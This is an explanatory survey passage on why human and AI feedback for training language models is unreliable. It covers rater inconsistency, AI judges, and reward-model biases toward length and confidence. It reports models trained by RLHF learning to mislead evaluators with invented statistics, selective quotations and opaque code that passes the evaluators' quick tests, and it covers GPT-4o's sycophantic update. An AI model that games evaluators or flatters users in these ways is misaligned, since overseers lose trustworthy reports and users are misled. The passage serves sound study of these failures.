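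Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain such differences, because these people had passed the attention checks and rated obviously harmless and harmful requests sensibly. But the theory of satisficing predicts that people will make less effort mainly on hard items, so someone can do both and still skim a paragraph about boron levels.

To compare raters, the researchers sorted the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything in the theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means their ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random set. Raters with below-median ratios, whom the researchers call more consistent, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average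 than the others.

Li and colleagues report in their summary that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Both figures overstate the effect of filtering. The 13.2 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the sample, so removing one half would shift the overall mean by only about 6.6. In the detailed results, the majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 requests (11%) when they used only the consistent half, and on 11 (7%) when they used only the inconsistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these. They also chose mostly borderline requests, where verdicts flip more easily than in an ordinary dataset.

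### Carelessness or a different view?

The ratio can also make a careful rater look inconsistent. Li and colleagues designed their requests to range from harmless to dangerous, and one theme can contain both. Suppose a theme has five requests about locks, ranging from how they work to how to break into a house unnoticed. A careful rater might score them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another might see the word "lock", think of burglary and give all five an 80. The second rater would have a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent, while the careful rater's ratio may be close to 1. The second rater's average is also 30 points higher, so raters like this could produce the link between consistency and severity that Ghafouri and colleagues found. If so, filtering by the ratio would remove people who read the requests carefully and keep those who reacted only to the topic.

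They did check whether filtering would exclude some groups, and found that age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. This makes the filter less likely to remove one demographic group, but it could still remove people who share a point of view. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal raters gave lower ones. These effects were small, and most of the variation in permissiveness is within these groups. If a filter removes mostly permissive people, the trained system will refuse more requests, whatever those people's backgrounds.

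Asking the same question twice would better show whether a rater has a stable view. Someone who rates the lock request at 30 both times does, even if everyone else says 80, while someone who says 30 and then 90 does not. Li and colleagues' participants rated each request only once, so their data can't distinguish stable raters from inconsistent ones. A stable score can still come from a shortcut, such as always reacting to the word "lock". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their measure would improve a reward model.

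### Replacing raters with AI judges

Developers can also ask a language model to choose between answers. A model doesn't get bored, and it often applies its criteria more consistently than a group of people. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measured how much of evaluators' scores a common set of preferences could not explain. This unexplained part was about a quarter as large for GPT-4o as for human evaluators, partly because the human scores came from many people with different tastes. Llama 3.1 was only slightly more consistent than the people.

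Wu gave fifteen AI models a version of the swap test. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4 and 33% of the time. The models could still see their own explanations, so Wu repeated the test with only their choices visible. Six models still caught nearly every swap, but four accepted it significantly more often than before, including DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 52%.

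The models did far worse under pressure. When a message correctly stated their choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. But a developer who uses an AI judge normally asks for one verdict and doesn't argue with it. The result is a reason not to give judges hints about which answer someone prefers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this, since judges changed their scores for identical items when a label said the item was the judge's own choice or another model's. Without the labels, the judges no longer significantly favoured their own choices.

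AI judges more recent than Wu's fifteen models also disagree with people fairly often. *DSArena* (2026) compared three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with human votes on 500 pairs of data analyses. Each matched the human choice 66 to 67% of the time, and the judges' votes produced different rankings of the AI systems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge predicted people's clear preferences only 60% of the time, while a reward model trained on other participants' choices reached 73%. If people repeat such choices 74% of the time, even a perfect predictor of their favourites would match only about 85% of their choices.

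Other studies found closer agreement. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an AI judge matched the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. Using the majority vote probably raised that figure, because it removes some individual error. Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and AI judges compare research ideas. Two AI judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, a person and an AI judge about 64%, and two people 44%. But people and AI judges preferred opposite ideas in at most 10% of cases, and many of their other disagreements arose because one of them had declared a tie.

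AI judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the annotators did. Adding more judges of this kind would only make the preference for formatting look more certain. But judges don't all share the same biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four automated judges favoured longer answers and one did not. A developer who checked only how often each judge agrees with people would miss this difference.

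Agreement with people is also a doubtful standard for AI judges when those people cut corners. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), pairs of annotators comparing answers to coding prompts agreed 94% of the time on the original prompts. On longer prompts that added a particular user's requirements, they agreed only 40% of the time, while the AI judges always agreed with one another. There were only 24 human comparisons of this kind, but the annotators said in interviews that they had sometimes skimmed very long answers and relied on rules of thumb. On these prompts, an AI judge that read everything might disagree with people because it was more accurate.

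The same question arises for *DSArena*, where AI judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while human voters gave more weight to visual clarity and presentation. The voters may have had good reason to value a clear chart, or they may have judged by the chart because checking the statistics takes much longer. Statisticians could settle this by checking a sample of the analyses on which the judges and voters disagreed.

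## Models trained to satisfy evaluators with little time

A quick check that works well on ordinary answers can fail once a developer trains a model to pass it. Suppose an AI system gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a busy evaluator approves any answer that quotes a source. If 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones quote a source, the evaluator approves 63 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so about 91% of the approved answers are right. That is a good result for a few seconds' work.

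The developer then trains the system to win the evaluator's approval, which it can do by answering more questions correctly or by putting a quotation in every answer. If quoting is easier to learn, the system still gets only 70 of 100 answers right but quotes something in all of them. The evaluator, checking the same way as before, now approves 30 wrong answers instead of 6. If answering correctly had been easier to learn, the same evaluator would mostly have rewarded accuracy, because it already approved right answers more often than wrong ones.

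### Length and a confident tone

Anyone can see how long an answer is without reading it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on three sets of preferences and measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Training on the set labelled by human raters lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the team compared only answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the rise in reward remained. That share was 27% for the automatically generated set and 53% for the set based on upvotes in a technical forum.

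The raters had favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the team balanced the training data for length, the correlation disappeared, and the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from the original labels except length. Wu found that reward models can come to favour longer answers even when labels are random, so the raters' shortcut may not fully explain the correlation.

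A confident tone is just as easy to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told chatbots to write in different tones. Crowdworkers marked the answers that contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Tone | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
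| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in authoritative answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The exact gaps are uncertain because the sample was small and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

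In a related experiment, the crowdworkers were careful enough to give the lower rating to an answer written for a different question more than 97% of the time. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay rates, they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. As the theory of satisficing predicts, they did the easy part of the task but skimped on harder work such as checking facts.

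Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, so training on such ratings could make a chatbot more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained this way, was more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

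*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to test whether training makes errors harder for people to catch, which neither earlier study tested. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the text, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

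The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were students with experience in Python. Readers earned $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. After a practice round, the team dropped candidates who were careless or blindly agreed with the model.

For the reading task, the team trained one model with a reward model built from earlier evaluators' judgments of similar arguments, and another with one built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program.

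| | Reading, reward from earlier evaluators | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong outputs. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

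The evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes on both the trained and the untrained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The time limit prevented a full check, even if evaluators wanted to do one. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so we can't tell how many of the errors evaluators would have caught with more time.

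Training had made the model's errors harder to catch with quick checks. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which readers could spot easily. After training, it argued consistently and supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's.

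### Could the model have learned to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the reading experiment left the model little chance to improve its accuracy. They found that the training code cut the texts so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models' input did not include the texts, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

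Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with a newer model, and gave the full texts to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but shortened the texts again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full texts.

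They did not repeat the test with human evaluators, so the model's remaining errors may still have become more convincing. Suppose evaluators accepted 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers accepted out of every 100 answers would fall slightly, from 24 to 20. With accuracy constant at 50%, that number would rise from 23 to 35.

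The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code also shortened about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming experiment's weakness is that the researchers chose the two-test reward themselves, although it predicted evaluators' verdicts almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's.

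In a reply published with the critique, the original team defends withholding the text from the reward model on the grounds that real evaluators can't check a long source for every answer either. That is a fair defense for evaluators who never open the source, but those in the study could search it for three minutes. The original team had also trained a model that was rewarded for being correct. Its accuracy improved, and the share of its wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less. If that run used the same shortened texts, the model was able to improve somewhat despite them, so the reward was partly to blame for the original result.

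The reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a model can get approval only by sounding right, but much weaker evidence about a model that can find the right answer. Many of the questions that a developer most needs people to judge may fall between these cases, because the model can sometimes find the answer but evaluators can rarely confirm it.

### What current reward models favour

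Developers now try to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and one older one on school mathematics. For each problem, they wrote a wrong answer and a correct answer of similar length, about 180 words, and a padded version of the correct answer with 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose it less often, so a long explanation could make them prefer a short wrong answer.

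The preference for confidence persists in all five reward models. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers, each model tended to prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, although an admission of doubt would be useful to someone relying on the answer. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The questions had known answers, and the effect could be smaller for open-ended advice.

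There is less evidence on formatting in current reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that they may favour lists even where prose would suit the content better, and *BiasReducer* (2026) still includes formatting, emojis and confident language among the biases it tests for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still says that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of their helpfulness. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the model, so developers should measure the direction of the bias before correcting it.

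### When a penalty for length costs accuracy

Subtracting points for length to correct a bias toward long answers can make another cue more important. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a recent reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
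| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have thought the penalty worked. One likely reason for the added confidence is that dropping hedges saves tokens, and the reward model tends to prefer answers without them anyway.

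Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so ordinary optimisation did not exploit the reward model's preference for confidence in this experiment. The experiment used one small chatbot, with four training runs per setting. A gentler penalty might have done less harm.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always show whether a correction to a reward model has removed a bias or moved the problem to another feature, because training produces answers that the set doesn't contain. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to tell. They recommend training a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or using the reward model to pick the best of several answers, and then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

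Fein and colleagues tried a more targeted correction. They averaged the reward model's internal representations of padded answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and used the difference as a measure of length. They then removed that component from each answer's representation before the model scored it. In the older reward model, this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. But removing a shortcut doesn't teach a reward model to recognise a correct answer, and average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8% when reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems.

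### Helping evaluators check

A developer can also make careful checking easier. Wen and colleagues list ways AI can help: splitting a task into smaller parts, writing tests, pointing out flaws and having two models debate. They noted in 2024 that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The debate studies they cite reach conflicting conclusions, as their titles show. One from 2022 concludes that a two-turn debate doesn't help people answer hard reading questions, while one from 2023 concludes that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts.

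Helping evaluators see errors may work better than paying them more to look harder. In the ball-counting experiments, a slightly easier screen raised accuracy about as much as a far larger reward. A good critique also makes errors easier to see. In the emissions study, many people missed errors that depended on accounting rules, and a critique that quoted the relevant rule next to the figure might have helped them.

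The program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests passed every test the evaluator wrote. Three tests drawn at random from the benchmark would have exposed it about 98% of the time, so better tests could help a lot. An AI assistant could write more demanding tests, but someone still has to know the right output for each one. If the assistant makes the same mistake as the program when it works out that output, the program will pass.

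Splitting up the reading task would be harder. Software could catch invented quotations in seconds by checking whether each one appears in the text. But it would not catch a genuine quotation that supports the wrong answer only because the argument leaves out the next paragraph. To catch that, an assistant would have to find the strongest passage against the chosen answer, and the evaluator would have to compare the two passages.

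Evaluators who get help from a critic also have to check its critiques. An evaluator with three minutes may accept a critique without checking it and repeat the critic's mistakes. If a developer trains the critic on evaluators' approval, its critiques can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, as the arguments in the reading task did. Rewarding the critic only for errors that a careful person later confirms would reduce this problem, though it still requires some careful checking.

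### Giving suspect labels less weight

Another approach leaves the evaluator alone and changes how the reward model learns. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the Bradley–Terry model with a multiplier, β, on the score gap. It has the same place in the formula as Xing's attention multiplier, but each label gets its own value. A language model acting as a judge first estimates D, the probability that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The multiplier is then

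β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With illustrative values of 10 for k and 0.5 for θ, a choice with a D of 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with a D of 0.9 gets 0.02. When two answers have equal scores, a label's effect on them is proportional to its β. Three suspect labels then have a combined weight of about 0.05, so a single trusted label on the other side outweighs them.

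This works because D depends on the answer the rater chose. If β depended only on the question, the three suspect labels and the trusted one would all shrink together, and the majority would still win.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke known biases. In one classic example, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. The team created the labels themselves instead of collecting them from real raters, and usually made the biased answer win three times out of four.

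On the larger of two datasets, the chatbot gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the biased labels reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6%. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the weighted method reached 82.7%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary training. Accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed. The weighted method had a similar advantage over ordinary training on the smaller dataset, but that dataset had only 21 test questions, so the improvement over the original chatbot could have been chance.

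The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy was over 80 points higher with the weights than with ordinary training. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the difference was at most one point. The judge also needed about 20 correctly labelled examples of each bias, because its judgments were sometimes consistently backwards.

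A judge this good may make the raters unnecessary. On the larger dataset, it correctly picked the more biased of the two answers 82% of the time, while only a quarter of the simulated raters' labels were right. The weights mostly kept the labels that agreed with the judge. The main comparisons used fixed or random values of β, so they don't show whether the method beats training on the judge's choices alone. Combining the two could be more useful with real raters, whose choices contain information that the judge lacks.

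It could also override people who have good reasons for an unusual choice. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method for cases where psychologists have long established that people reason badly.

A judge can recognise the error in the Linda problem from the text alone, but errors made in haste are harder to detect. To know whether a rater was wrong to pick the more fluent tax answer, the judge would have to do the five-minute check that the rater skipped.

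## Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. Part of the model's training had rewarded it for answers like those that users had given a thumbs-up. These users had no time limit, unlike the evaluators who had three minutes to check a story, but they also had no instructions and no reason to check an answer before clicking.

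### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April 2025, and the longer, more technical *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May.

The update reached all users by Friday 25 April, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Besides flattering people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

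### What OpenAI knows about the cause and what it suspects

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

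OpenAI knows what it changed in training, but it is more cautious about how those changes led to flattery. Its "early assessment" is that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up data "likely" added to the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI was less guarded in its first account, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive and insincere as a result.

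Changes that each look harmless can together make training reward flattery. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and that each of three changes moves the total score 0.2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.3 points after one change and by 0.1 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. A developer who tested each change separately would not have seen this reversal.

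OpenAI could test how much the clicks mattered by retraining the model with every change except the thumbs signal and measuring how much it flatters people. Neither account reports such a test or gives the signal's weight. The clicks plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but the accounts don't establish that they were the main cause.

### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs it on sets of test questions, has experts talk to it and gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The April 2025 update generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not include a test for it.

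Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If clicks favour flattery during training, they will favour it in the test too, so a model that has become worse by flattering users more will score better. The reward models trained on corrupted labels had the same problem, since the scores they gave kept rising whether or not the answers improved. The testers' impressions were less precise than the A/B test but depended less on the training signal.

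### Few people click

According to Nam and colleagues, the Google developers mentioned earlier gave ratings in only about 2% of their conversations with a coding assistant. A large company can still collect many ratings. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, report that users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If they rated the answer to one message in ten thousand, OpenAI would get 1.8 million ratings a week. The low rate matters mainly because the people who rate answers, or the answers they rate, may not be typical.

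Most ratings people give are positive. In the Claude data behind *Who's in Charge?*, about 80% of roughly 564,000 rated interactions had a thumbs-up. The share of all answers that users were happy with could be different, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to click.

The design of the buttons also affects what people tell the developer. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of them recruited because they had given feedback. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, but only 29% had written a comment. Those who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and social or ethical concerns were their least common motive. By May 2024, a list of preset complaints had replaced the open text box that appeared after a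 thumbs-down.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the interface encourages feedback that is simple, frequent and individual. Among respondents who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This can't be a typical rate, given how the researchers found these people, and respondents may also have overestimated how often they clicked. But if a minority clicks this often, its tastes will count for far more than everyone else's. Daily users were more likely to have used the buttons. Among respondents who had given no feedback, the most common reason was not knowing they could.

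### How selective clicking creates a preference

Flattering answers can get more thumbs-up clicks than candid ones even when users are no happier with them. In this invented example, ChatGPT gives 5,000 flattering answers and 5,000 candid ones, and 70% of users are satisfied with each kind. Satisfied users click thumbs-up on 3% of the flattering answers and 1% of the candid ones, while dissatisfied users click thumbs-down on 2% of both. The thumbs-up rates differ perhaps because a compliment makes people want to return it. Someone who learns of a flaw in their business plan may be glad to know but feel less like clicking.

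| | Flattering answers | Candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Thumbs-up clicks | 105 | 35 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Thumbs-down clicks | 30 | 30 |
| Approval among those who clicked | 78% | 54% |

The 24-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so a statistical test would wrongly indicate a difference in satisfaction.

The distortion follows a simple formula:

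odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = odds that a user is satisfied × (click rate of satisfied users / click rate of dissatisfied users)

The odds that a user is satisfied are 70 to 30, or 2.33, for both kinds of answer. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of satisfied users' click rate to dissatisfied users' click rate gives the odds of a thumbs-up. That ratio is 1.5 for flattering answers and 0.5 for candid ones, so the odds are 3.5 for flattering answers and 1.17 for candid ones. Candid answers would have to satisfy 87.5% of users to match the approval rate that flattering answers get by satisfying 70%. A reward model trained to predict these clicks would score flattering answers about 1.1 points higher, roughly nine times the false gap in the earlier example of raters who lean towards some feature.

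Selective clicking doesn't always change the ranking. If satisfied users clicked 1.5 times as often as dissatisfied ones on every kind of answer, approval would be too high everywhere, but answers that satisfied more people would still rank higher. The ranking goes wrong when the ratio differs between kinds of answer. A developer can check for this by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. With 400 replies for each kind of answer, and few refusals, both estimates would usually be within 5 points of 70%, and the 24-point gap would disappear.

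### What happens when a company asks everyone

In October 2019, the games store Steam began asking players for reviews instead of waiting for them, apparently after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After Steam made the change, reviews just above three hours became 4.25 times as common as those just below, and the gap between the two groups in the share of positive reviews grew by 6.6 percentage points. Games don't suddenly improve after three hours, so most of this increase probably comes from a change in who wrote reviews.

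Using the same kind of formula as the example above, Chen and colleagues show that a prompt leaves the order of products unchanged if it multiplies each product's odds of a positive review by the same factor. On Steam, ratings agreed with critics about as well just after the change as before it, which suggests that the order did not shift much at first. Agreement was lower by 2021–22.

The prompt made the ratings slower to reflect changes in players' opinions. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play as an early sign of these changes. Before the prompt, when the early reviews moved by 10 points in a month, reviews just above the three-hour mark moved by 7.3 points. Afterwards they moved by only 1.8. For the same 10-point change, reviews just below the mark moved by 8.1 points before the prompt and 6.4 after it. Above the mark, a label with fixed boundaries, such as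 "mostly positive", changed in 12% of downturns, compared with 42% before. The score still fell after failures that the games' developers acknowledged publicly, because these led to complaints. It fell by 2.9 points, compared with 1.0 before the prompt.

An AI company that starts asking for ratings should therefore reset any alarm that goes off when approval falls below a fixed level. It should also ask people at random points. Steam's prompt reached only players who had played for three hours, and a chatbot that asked only at the end of a long conversation would miss people who gave up after one bad answer.

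### A rating given before the result is known

People usually judge an answer as soon as they have read it, so their clicks could miss errors even if everyone responded. Someone who gets the fluent but wrong tax answer may click thumbs-up straight away and learn of the mistake only when the tax office contacts them a year later. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT did not let people change their feedback once they had sent it, so the thumbs-up would stand.

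*Who's in Charge?* provides evidence of this problem. It used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions. In some, the chatbot agreed with the user that strangers were conspiring against them, and in others it wrote every message the user sent to a romantic partner. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Severe cases are rare, and even the most common type appears in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations.

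Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values. This may be because users who still believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to complain, unlike those who regret sending a message on the chatbot's advice. The comparison is partly circular, because the classifier often identified the second group by their expressions of regret. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some of the high approval could arise because users may be more likely to rate a response that tells them they are right.

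The mix of people who click can also change over time. The share of rated Claude conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people click to report them, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining rated conversations. The clicks a developer trains on could then come increasingly from people seeking support, even if the product's users haven't changed.

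### What users know that raters don't

Users have one large advantage over paid raters, because the result affects them. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the code runs, and a person planning a trip knows which cities they wanted to visit. OpenAI still describes the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

How much this advantage helps depends on how soon users find out whether the answer works. Chatterji and colleagues used an AI classifier to judge from a user's next message whether they seemed satisfied. By July 2025, satisfied messages were more than four times as common as dissatisfied ones. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, which includes small talk, personal reflection and role play, but only 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. ChatGPT may be better at conversation than at code, but the gap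 may also arise because users can see at once that a program crashes or a picture shows the wrong thing, and have no comparable way to spot bad advice about a friendship. A company that rewarded satisfaction equally across topics could therefore get its most favourable feedback on the topics where users are least able to check the answers.

### Learning from what people write next

Developers can learn more from follow-up messages than from button clicks. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) counts a message as feedback if the user comments on the answer's quality, as in "that's wrong", or rephrases the question. Users often explain in these messages what went wrong, and they don't need to make an extra click.

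They also avoid the problem survey researchers found with filter questions, where an honest "yes" led to more work. A user who complains to a chatbot gets another attempt at the answer, and so benefits from being honest. This may be why users of the Chinese assistant mentioned earlier repeated questions far more often than they clicked "dislike".

Nam and colleagues found that the Google developers expressed a feeling about the previous answer in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of clicks. They used a language model to classify the messages. In a sample, the model's labels matched human judgments for 85% of negative messages and 69% of positive ones. Developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15 between sentiment and return. The messages therefore contain information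 about satisfaction but predict little about any one person.

Silence remains a problem because, as with an unedited draft, an AI developer can't tell whether someone who left was satisfied or had given up. About 7% of the Google developers' turns were negative and only 1% were positive, probably because a complaint helps get a better answer and praise doesn't. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), on training models from user conversations, reports positive feedback in 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied people often leave.

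The balance between praise and complaint also varies between studies. At Google, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by seven to one, while Chatterji and colleagues found more than four positive messages for every negative one in ChatGPT. The users, tasks and classifiers all differed, so neither ratio measures the share of good answers. A developer can learn more by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model and applying the same classifier to both.

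Positive feedback seems to be less trustworthy than negative feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts which led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Someone who persuades a chatbot to write something abusive may well thank it, so a developer who rewarded every answer that users gave thanks for would encourage abusive ones. Thanks can also be as superficial as a click. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a person asks how Hinduism differs from Buddhism and replies "Thank you" to the answer, but someone who has to ask that question can't easily tell whether the answer is accurate.

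*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* therefore concentrated on complaints, using them to find where a model was failing and studying whether a stronger model could help correct it. This approach requires less of users, who only have to notice that something is wrong. But it misses errors that nobody notices, and Nam and colleagues point out that people also get frustrated with correct answers they don't understand.

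Complaints can also become misleading once a developer trains a model to avoid them. Cursor's coding model learned to ask questions instead of making risky changes, and a chatbot could learn to agree with people because they rarely object to hearing that they are right. A developer could avoid rewarding that agreement by using complaints only to choose which conversations an expert should read. The expert would also need to read a random sample of conversations without complaints, because successful flattery would not draw any.

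### What OpenAI promised to change

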